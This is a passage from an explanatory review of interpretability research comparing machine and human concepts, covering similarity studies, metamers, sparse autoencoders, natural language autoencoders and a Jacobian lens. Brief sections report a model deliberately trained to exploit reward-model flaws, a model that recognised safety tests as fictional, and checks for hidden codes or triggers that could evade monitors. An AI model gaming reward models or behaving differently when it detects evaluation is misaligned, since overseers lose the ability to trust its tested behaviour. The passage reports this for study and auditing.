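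In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of test to language models and to multimodal models, which also accept images. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgements about the 1,854 objects and derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped the objects much as people do. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in several brain regions, including areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), the multimodal models matched human choices better than the language-only models. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

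That conclusion fits the evidence, though the study first appeared in July 2024 and its models are now old. The animal dimension in VGG-16 is a reason not to rely too heavily on readable labels, some of which are ambiguous even for people. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human similarity judgements, among them "wood-related or brown" and "paper-related or flat". A model could match the first of these by tracking either the material or the colour. The objects have everyday names, so a distinction that people lack would show up only if it changed how a model groups them.

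Agreement also varies with the kind of property. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text develop a shared structure that predicts human judgements well. But in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that text-only models fail to recover the features tied to perception and movement.

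### Robins, penguins and economical categories

Two systems can agree on which things belong to a category but differ on how typical each one is. People, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent these differences in typicality. They digitised ratings from three psychology studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 models. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. The test requires access to them, so the researchers could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

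The researchers first used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. The models averaged about 0.55, each measured at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, equalling or beating models a hundred times larger.

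The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with the human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best also tended to match the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. A weak correlation does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model might store typicality in some other form and still answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the better example of a bird.

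Their last comparison concerns economy. They gave every way of grouping the items a cost:

cost = information the groups carry + average squared distance of items from their group's centre

The first term is the number of bits one learns about an item's identity from knowing its group. For eight items in two groups of four, it is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and if each item has its own group, it is 3 bits. Small groups increase this term, but large groups tend to be more spread out, so keeping the total low requires a compromise. The models' clusters always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

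This inference seems stronger than the measurement supports. The second term measures the spread between embeddings, which k-means keeps low by grouping embeddings that lie close together. People did not form their categories to reduce that spread, so some of the gap would probably appear whatever strategy they use. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between how efficient a model's grouping was by this measure and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

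### Inputs that a network treats as the same

These comparisons use objects that researchers picked, so they can miss cases like the snooker ball. Metamers avoid this problem by starting from the network. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural picture or sound but produces almost the same activations at some stage of a network. If the network ignores only what people also ignore, people should still recognise the metamer.

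To make metamers, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a natural picture through a network and recorded the activations at one stage. They then used gradient descent to change a random noise image, with the network's weights fixed, until the activations it produced at that stage nearly matched the recorded ones. In these networks each stage receives its input from the one before, so a match at one stage carries through to the final answer. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than two random pictures' activations would match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

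About twenty people per experiment then sorted original pictures and metamers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the originals. With metamers from the latest stages, their performance was close to chance and many of the pictures looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as easily as the originals. This happened with all ten standard vision models tested, five of them trained on larger datasets. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people had to identify a word from 793 options.

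A bias towards texture does not explain the failure. Geirhos and colleagues had strengthened shape bias by training networks on repainted pictures, but networks trained this way produced metamers that were just as hard to recognise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise. Training against adversarial attacks made metamers considerably easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images.

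Metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples, because their changes have little effect on the network but are overwhelming to people. Separately trained networks often detect the same faint patterns, but Feather and colleagues found less overlap in the changes that networks are insensitive to. Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of various vision models, the metamers that other networks recognised best also tended to be the easiest for people to recognise. Much of the gap between people and a network therefore comes from blind spots specific to that network.

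The test also reveals differences that comparisons with the brain do not. Three of the first five vision models were among the top four on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, yet people could not recognise their late metamers. Passing the test proves little, since a network that merely copied its input would pass. Feather and colleagues could not make human metamers this way without access to the brain's responses and connections. Individual people might have blind spots of their own, but the researchers doubt that such blind spots are inevitable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses feedback from human observers.

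### Retraining networks on human judgements

Researchers who can measure the gap can also train a network to close it. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues adjusted a large vision model's representations to fit the THINGS judgements, which came from 12,340 people, and took account of how uncertain people were. The resulting "teacher" matched 61.7% of the human choices in the test data, against a ceiling of 66.67%. To get a much larger training set from this fairly small amount of human data, the researchers used the teacher to label ten million new triplets of ImageNet pictures, then retrained other vision models on those labels.

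The retrained models were tested against new human judgements of object triplets at three levels. Some triplets contained objects from broadly different categories, some contained objects from a single category, and the rest contained two objects from one class and one from another.

| Type of triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
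| Within one category | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

ViT-B, an image classifier, scored lowest. It matched people's choices barely more often than chance when the pictures came from broadly different categories, although it did well when two of them came from the same class. It could tell classes apart but captured little of how they relate. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar texture, colour or background. After retraining, it placed them near other animals. Some scores exceed the agreement among people because the researchers compared models with the majority's choice, which a model can match more often than individuals match each other.

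More general training did not remove the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two multimodal Google models, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models before those were retrained, but did clearly worse than the retrained versions.

Retraining also improved the models at other tasks. Given one labelled example per class, they classified pictures better in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. The human arrangement of categories evidently contained useful information that the networks had lacked. But Muttenthaler and colleagues say that human judgement is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

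### Do models converge on their own?

The retrained vision models became more like each other as well as more like people. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models are growing more alike even without such retraining. They find that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. They propose that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and name the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

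How closely two models appear to agree can depend on whether the measure is local or global. Neighbour overlap, a local measure, is the proportion of an item's nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. If three of a picture's five nearest neighbours are the same, the overlap is 0.6. A global measure, such as representational similarity analysis, compares all the similarities between items at once. Two maps that agree about which villages are next to each other but put the provinces in different places would score well on neighbour overlap and badly on a global measure.

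Some of the agreement may also be an effect of model size. Researchers can find the chance level of a similarity score by shuffling the items in one model, so that its cat is paired with the other model's teapot, and recalculating the score. Only the part above this level is evidence of shared structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) recalibrated the measures to correct for model size. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the evidence for global convergence then became substantially weaker, but the agreement between local neighbourhoods remained. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

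Later work has mostly accepted that the choice of measure is central. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order the possible standards of agreement by strength in a lattice. In their account, the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. Models could therefore continue to show neighbour overlap without ever meeting the stronger standard.

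Other critics question what the models are supposed to be converging to. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a set of events with certain probabilities. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure, but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone does not establish what a representation is about, and that without a stronger criterion, a spurious correlation could count as shared content under Huh and colleagues' hypothesis.

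Convergence might seem more likely among models of matter, because they all describe things that obey the same physical laws. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins on five datasets. The models differed in architecture, training task and form of input, but their representations agreed significantly, and the agreement grew as performance improved. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models learn a common representation of physical reality, and propose judging how general a model is by comparing its representations of familiar and unfamiliar structures. Unfamiliar structures are the harder test, because models with similar training data could agree on familiar ones just by learning the same regularities in that data, including its artefacts.

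### Why agreement among machines is not agreement with people

Two networks that both match people closely must also resemble each other, but networks can be similar without matching people closely. In the snooker ball example, a second network with the same ten distances as the first would have a correlation of 1 with it, but each would have a correlation of only 0.50 with the person.

Such cases already exist in real networks, including the image classifiers that share faint patterns and the small networks that add numbers using circles. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that two separately trained systems could learn the same distinction before people can adequately describe it.

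Agreement among machines may still be a clue to agreement with people. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the features networks share are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. The metamer results point in a similar direction, since people did best with the metamers that other networks also recognised. But researchers have to include people in the comparison to find out whether they agree with the machines. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes that Huh and colleagues mention agreement with the brain only briefly, and *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* says it is unclear whether a similar universal structure exists in human brains and behaviour. Two models of materials could agree on a distinction that no chemist draws, and comparing only the models would not reveal that chemists don't share it.

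## Finding a concept inside a model before anyone has named it

Similarity judgements can show that a model groups things differently from people, but not which internal distinction is responsible. To find that distinction, researchers have to search the model's activations. The simplest search methods start from a human label.

### Searching with a label

The usual probe is a logistic regression. From the model's activation *z*, it estimates the probability that an input has the labelled property as

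*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w · z* + *c*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* until the estimates fit the labels. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

TCAV also tests whether the output depends on the concept. Researchers get the vector for stripes by fitting a linear classifier that separates the activations for striped pictures from those for random ones. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. They then calculate, for many zebra pictures, whether moving the picture's activations slightly along the vector would raise the network's "zebra" score. If it would for nearly all the pictures, the score depends on something close to stripes.

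Neither method can find a concept the investigator didn't already have in mind, because labels for stripes can only yield a direction for stripes. Suppose the network separates regular stripes from irregular ones. The probe will still find the direction that best fits the label "stripes", and the finer distinction will show up, if at all, as a few unexplained errors. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. Models can represent a vast number of distinctions, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones, perhaps because most of their tools are designed to find only those.

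### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers could avoid labels by reading individual neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as only a few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates each activation *x* as

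*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is a feature, a learned direction of length 1, and *f*ᵢ is its strength for this input. Strengths are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero. The list *b* is the same for every input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a layer of the language model GPT-2 that produces 768 numbers. Its sparse autoencoders had between 768 and 98,304 features, with typically about 40 active at a time.

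An encoder calculates the strengths from the activation, and a decoder adds up the directions to give a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training lowers the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this term prevents the encoder from producing neat labels that lose the original activation. The second term penalises the total strength, and the number *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

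Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and *b* is zero. The first two features reproduce the activation with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third reproduces it alone with strength 5, so its penalty is lower. With *λ* = 0.1, the best strength is 4.95, because reducing the strength slightly below 5 lowers the penalty more than it increases the error. A popular variant called TopK avoids this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths.

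To inspect a feature, researchers read the inputs on which it is strongest and compare them with inputs on which it is weak. To test it, they change its strength partway through the model's computation, from *f*ᵢ to some new value *f*ᵢ′:

*x*′ = *x* + (*f*ᵢ′ − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

The remaining layers then run from *x*′, and the researchers see how the output changes. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic manipulated a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot mention the bridge in all its answers.

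Both steps are necessary. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which features tracked readable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation. A change in output can also be misleading, because a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model. They recommend comparing the effect with the effect of pushing in matched random directions, and repeating the test on data that wasn't used to choose the feature.

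### Unknown in advance, or unknown to people?

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some large comparisons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks that required detecting a concept in text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than ordinary probes on the original activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that simple methods detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting a model to talk about a chosen concept also worked better than strengthening a feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority in response to such results.

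Peng and colleagues argue that these tests use sparse autoencoders for the wrong task, because the researcher supplies the concept in each one. An autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the original has an advantage. But unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can produce a list of candidate concepts.

Their main evidence comes from two projects. In one, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting did, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. In the other, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended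 in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions on the model confirmed this.

The distinction fits the results, though there are few positive ones, and the same five researchers wrote both the headline study and the paper that cites it as evidence. A mistaken feature also does less harm in discovery, because researchers can check each hypothesis afterwards. But "unknown" here means that nobody specified the concept in advance. People already had the concept of a rabbit, and they learned that the model used it earlier than expected. The headline method also needs a description of every feature it proposes, so it would tend to miss divergent concepts that are hard to describe. These projects are good evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal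 familiar concepts in unexpected roles, but weaker evidence that they can find concepts people lack.

### When known concepts conflict

Another approach is to look for signs that a set of human concepts is incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But by diving into the ocean, the traveller can get closer to both. Without a concept of depth, the traveller can't make sense of how the two distances are related.

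To look for such cases in a model, the researchers compare two known concepts with one feature from a sparse autoencoder. They give each pair a similarity between −1 and 1, and call the three frustrated if

sign(A, B) ≠ sign(A, feature) × sign(B, feature)

For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Depth opposes both distances, and two negatives multiply to a positive. The opposition between the distances is surprising because one would expect two things that both oppose depth to go together.

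Frustration involves no logical contradiction. For example, the vote shares of three parties can all be negatively related, since a gain for one party is a loss for the others. Frustration is therefore only a hint that another concept may be needed to explain how the known ones relate.

The known concepts come from a concept bottleneck model, which predicts human concepts from the activation and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Parisini and colleagues measure similarity by how strongly two directions affect the outcome together, mostly in cases where the prediction is uncertain. In 50 simulations of each kind of world, this measure gave higher frustration for a round Earth than for a flat one, while ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish them. In another 600 artificial datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the known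 ones than when it reinforced them. Unrestricted models did equally well in both cases, so the conflict had not made the task harder.

They also tested the method on real data. One model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment. These concepts oppose each other, but both rise with the intensity of feeling, a concept the researchers had left out. Another model had to distinguish gulls from terns by their white upperparts and gull-like shape, without the concept of a solid wing pattern. In both tests, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the two known ones.

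The evidence from real data is thin. Both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0488), and each came from ten splits of a single dataset. The researchers also chose the missing concepts, after checking that they conflicted with the known ones. The tests therefore show that the score responds to a known omission. In these experiments, nobody started from a high score and found a concept that was new to them. The method does give researchers a place to start, because for any two known concepts it picks out the feature that conflicts with them most.

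### Different runs, different features

That feature comes from one trained sparse autoencoder, and a second training run might not produce it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features across the two runs and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between its direction and its match's was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

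Other groups have since varied more aspects of the training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 runs with different random starts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, changed the number of features and the training texts. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the amount of data.

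| Source | What differed | Model and number of features | Features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random start | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Random start | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Random start | GPT-2, 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | Number of features | Two embedding models, 4,096 against every larger size up to 131,072 | 69–73% |
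| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | Training texts | Two embedding models, 16,384 | 26–59% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million tokens against 500 million | Gemma-2-2B | 29% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the models, autoencoder variants and matching rules differ. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller sets of features, and more with the older penalty-based variant than with TopK. Still, a scientist who trains a single sparse autoencoder can't assume that any particular feature would appear again in another one.

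A feature can have a sensible description and still not appear in another run. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description predicted well where it would be active. Its closest match in the second run responded to short fragments inside longer words. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

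Features that fail to recur across runs are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. Each unstable feature therefore matters little individually, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. The runs may be dividing that region in different, arbitrary ways. Unstable features were also active less often, which is a problem for science because a rare but important pattern could easily be among them.

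The number of features also affects which concepts a sparse autoencoder learns. Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders pick up things that smaller ones miss. One with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", for example, while one with 768 had nothing similar. But larger ones also combine simple properties into single features. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each coloured shape activates only one, which the penalty favours for the same reason it favoured (0.6, 0.8) in the toy example. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E.

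They conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives a complete set of basic features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg disagree. They propose that models do have such a set, and that larger sparse autoencoders recover it in order of how common the features are. On this theory, a broad feature may disappear as the number of features grows, then return as it grows further. They observed this with a feature for words beginning with "a". The feature no longer disappeared when they let the smaller sparse autoencoders use as many features at once as the largest. They also found a high overlap between the features from different sizes, which supports the theory but does not remove the dependence on the random start.

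A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has learned the features it would learn from more data. Ghosh and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens, or units of text, reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. In one set-up, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the larger run.

### What the features leave out

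No sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly. In the GPT-2 experiments, increasing the number of features 64-fold, from 768 to 49,152, reduced the average squared error by a little over half, from 2.72 to 1.21. The model predicted text almost as well from the larger autoencoder's reconstruction as from the original activations, but the remaining error may still be important. Squared error and prediction quality are both averages, so a concept that matters in one text in a million barely affects either, and training does little to produce a feature for it.

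Other concepts are in the reconstruction but hard to separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two properties always occur together in the training data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart. This is the same problem as with the elephant's outline and skin, but here it arises in the tool researchers use to examine the model.

A sparse autoencoder can also break up a concept that isn't a single direction. The circle of weekdays needs at least two dimensions, so representing it takes several features. Someone who inspects them one by one may find a feature for the start of the week and another for the weekend without noticing that the days form a cycle. There are many equally good ways to divide a circle, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues, who expect different runs to divide it differently. In such cases, the group of features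 is a better candidate for the concept than any one of them.

### Calling a feature a discovery

A scientist who finds a promising feature should first retrain the sparse autoencoder with different random starts and sizes. If the feature keeps returning, it is a reasonable unit to study. If only the surrounding region returns, any claim should be about the region. The scientist should then run the same procedure on an untrained network, because Heap and colleagues obtained plausible descriptions of features even from language models with random weights, where the descriptions couldn't refer to anything the models had learned.

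To find concepts that have no name, Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that researchers can locate repeatedly and that have consistent effects when changed, but that no proposed label fits well. A mixture of familiar concepts could look much the same. In a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found one that responded both to mentions of "transform" and to questions about the robots of the *Transformers* franchise. In a larger autoencoder, with 131,072 features, the franchise had its own feature. Someone who had seen only the smaller autoencoder might have looked for a single concept linking the word to the robots.

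A feature that passes these checks tells researchers something about the model, but they need evidence from outside the model to show that it also describes the world. For the headline study, that evidence is fairly easy to get. Researchers can turn a feature into a statement about what attracts readers and test that statement on headlines that neither the language model nor the sparse autoencoder has processed.

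## Putting a machine's concept into words

Someone has to say what a feature means before researchers can test it against the world. In the headline study, a language model did this, and there are now several other ways to turn activations into words. Each method has its own score, which tends to measure something slightly different from whether the description is correct.

### Labelling a feature from its examples

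The usual automated method for labeling a feature copies what a person would do. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023 for single neurons, and others now apply it to the features of sparse autoencoders. A language model reads the passages on which the feature is strongest and writes a short label. A language model given only the label then predicts how strong the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real strengths.

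Suppose a feature's strongest examples all come from reports of sled-dog races, and the labeller writes "dogs". The strengths below are invented.

| Passage | Real strength | Predicted from "dogs" | Predicted from "racing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sled-dog race | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Horse race | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleeping poodle | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Bus timetable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.31** | **0.99** |

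The label "dogs" would look excellent if it were tested on more passages about sled-dog races. Only the passages about the horse and the poodle show that the feature tracks racing, so the choice of test passages matters as much as the labeller. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest and least reliable stage of work with sparse autoencoders.

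A low score is hard to interpret because the labeller may have misdescribed the feature, the feature may mix unrelated things, or it may track something that English has no phrase for. The labeller always returns an English phrase, so when a concept differs from human ones, it will tend to get the name of the closest human concept.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a whole activation at once, without first breaking it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five snippets of text about it.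 The reconstructor produces a reconstruction of the activation from this text alone. Training lowers the average squared error between the activation *h* and its reconstruction, as it does in a sparse autoencoder. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

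1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The loss does not require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs drifted into gibberish while their scores rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, then trained both parts on the resulting summaries. This brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

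The resulting descriptions can reveal things researchers hadn't thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began its answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

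Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the couplet that ends in "rabbit". They took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line and replaced the words connected with the rabbit rhyme, so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "habit" became "house". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between these, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the model:

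*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. When *α* was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some verses were odd, but it shows that the words had some connection with what the model was doing.

Text can also express what several features have in common. In another test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. A sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The NLA sometimes described these habits as reward-model biases, the idea that connected them.

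### What a good reconstruction leaves unchecked

NLAs often produce false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the output might include a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They advise reading NLAs for themes. Readers can check claims about the passage against the text, but they have no equivalent source for checking claims about what the model was "thinking".

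*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a description can reconstruct an activation well even if it contains a false claim. Given a description, a scorer picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. But when the researchers falsified one claim in a description, the reconstruction error rose by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees when they swapped in the description of a different activation.

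One false claim adds little to the reconstruction error. Every reconstruction already misses its target, and the false claim moved it almost at right angles to the existing error. If a reconstruction misses by 10 units and an edit shifts it sideways by 1, the new error is √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. A description can therefore score well by distinguishing activations from one another, even if some of its claims are wrong.

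An NLA can also score well by copying. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that received the activations from 12 consecutive positions. It quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The full system scored about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens scored 0.64, so a score of 0.64 requires no interpretation of the activations. The quoting doesn't seem to have harmed the NLA's performance on other tests.

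A private code, like copying, could pass information without describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Researchers are trying to make the score more demanding. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and rescales the similarity between an activation and its reconstruction so that chance counts as zero:

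(similarity − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

If the chance level is 0.8, an impressive-looking similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a description usually fits many activations, while the standard method predicts only one. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 half the time and −1.41 and 1.41 a quarter of the time each. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average squared error, so the usual score can't distinguish them. Lek and colleagues instead train the verbalizer on the whole range of compatible activations. In three families of open models, this limited the growth of false claims and bad writing during training.

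The 20 to 40% that an NLA fails to reconstruct is ambiguous evidence of divergent concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some of it may be information the model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a behaviour that someone has hidden in the model. But it could equally be ordinary detail that did not fit into fewer than 500 tokens.

### The words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds out which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to an activation *h* would affect the model's final layer at the same position and at all later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

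*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

This table of numbers, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the final layer changes for a small change in each number of *h*. The lens applies it to an activation and lets the model's usual output step, *W*, turn the result into a probability for every token:

softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" converts scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list serve as the description.

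Averaging across prompts separates a pattern's general effect on a word from its effect in one context. Suppose that strengthening a pattern raises the score of "trick" by 3, 1 and 2 in three prompts. It also raises the score of "Paris" by 6 in the first prompt, which is about France, but lowers it by 4 and 2 in the others. The average change is 2 for "trick" and 0 for "Paris", so only "trick" appears in the lens.

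When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes listed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing those representations could lead to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before, which is good evidence that the model was using them.

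Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be made by adding together a few of the lens's word directions, each with a positive strength. It resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features already have names. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many brain processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting a picture that pops into someone's head, which they can describe, with adjusting their posture, which they usually don't notice.

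Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, but they may still be translatable. For example, models represent the length of a line in characters, which anyone can understand whether or not a model is about to mention it. The basic lens has directions only for single tokens, so it misses concepts that take a phrase to express. Its lists are also noisy in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Because it starts from the model's vocabulary, it can represent a concept that has no word only through related words.

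### Teaching a frozen model a new word

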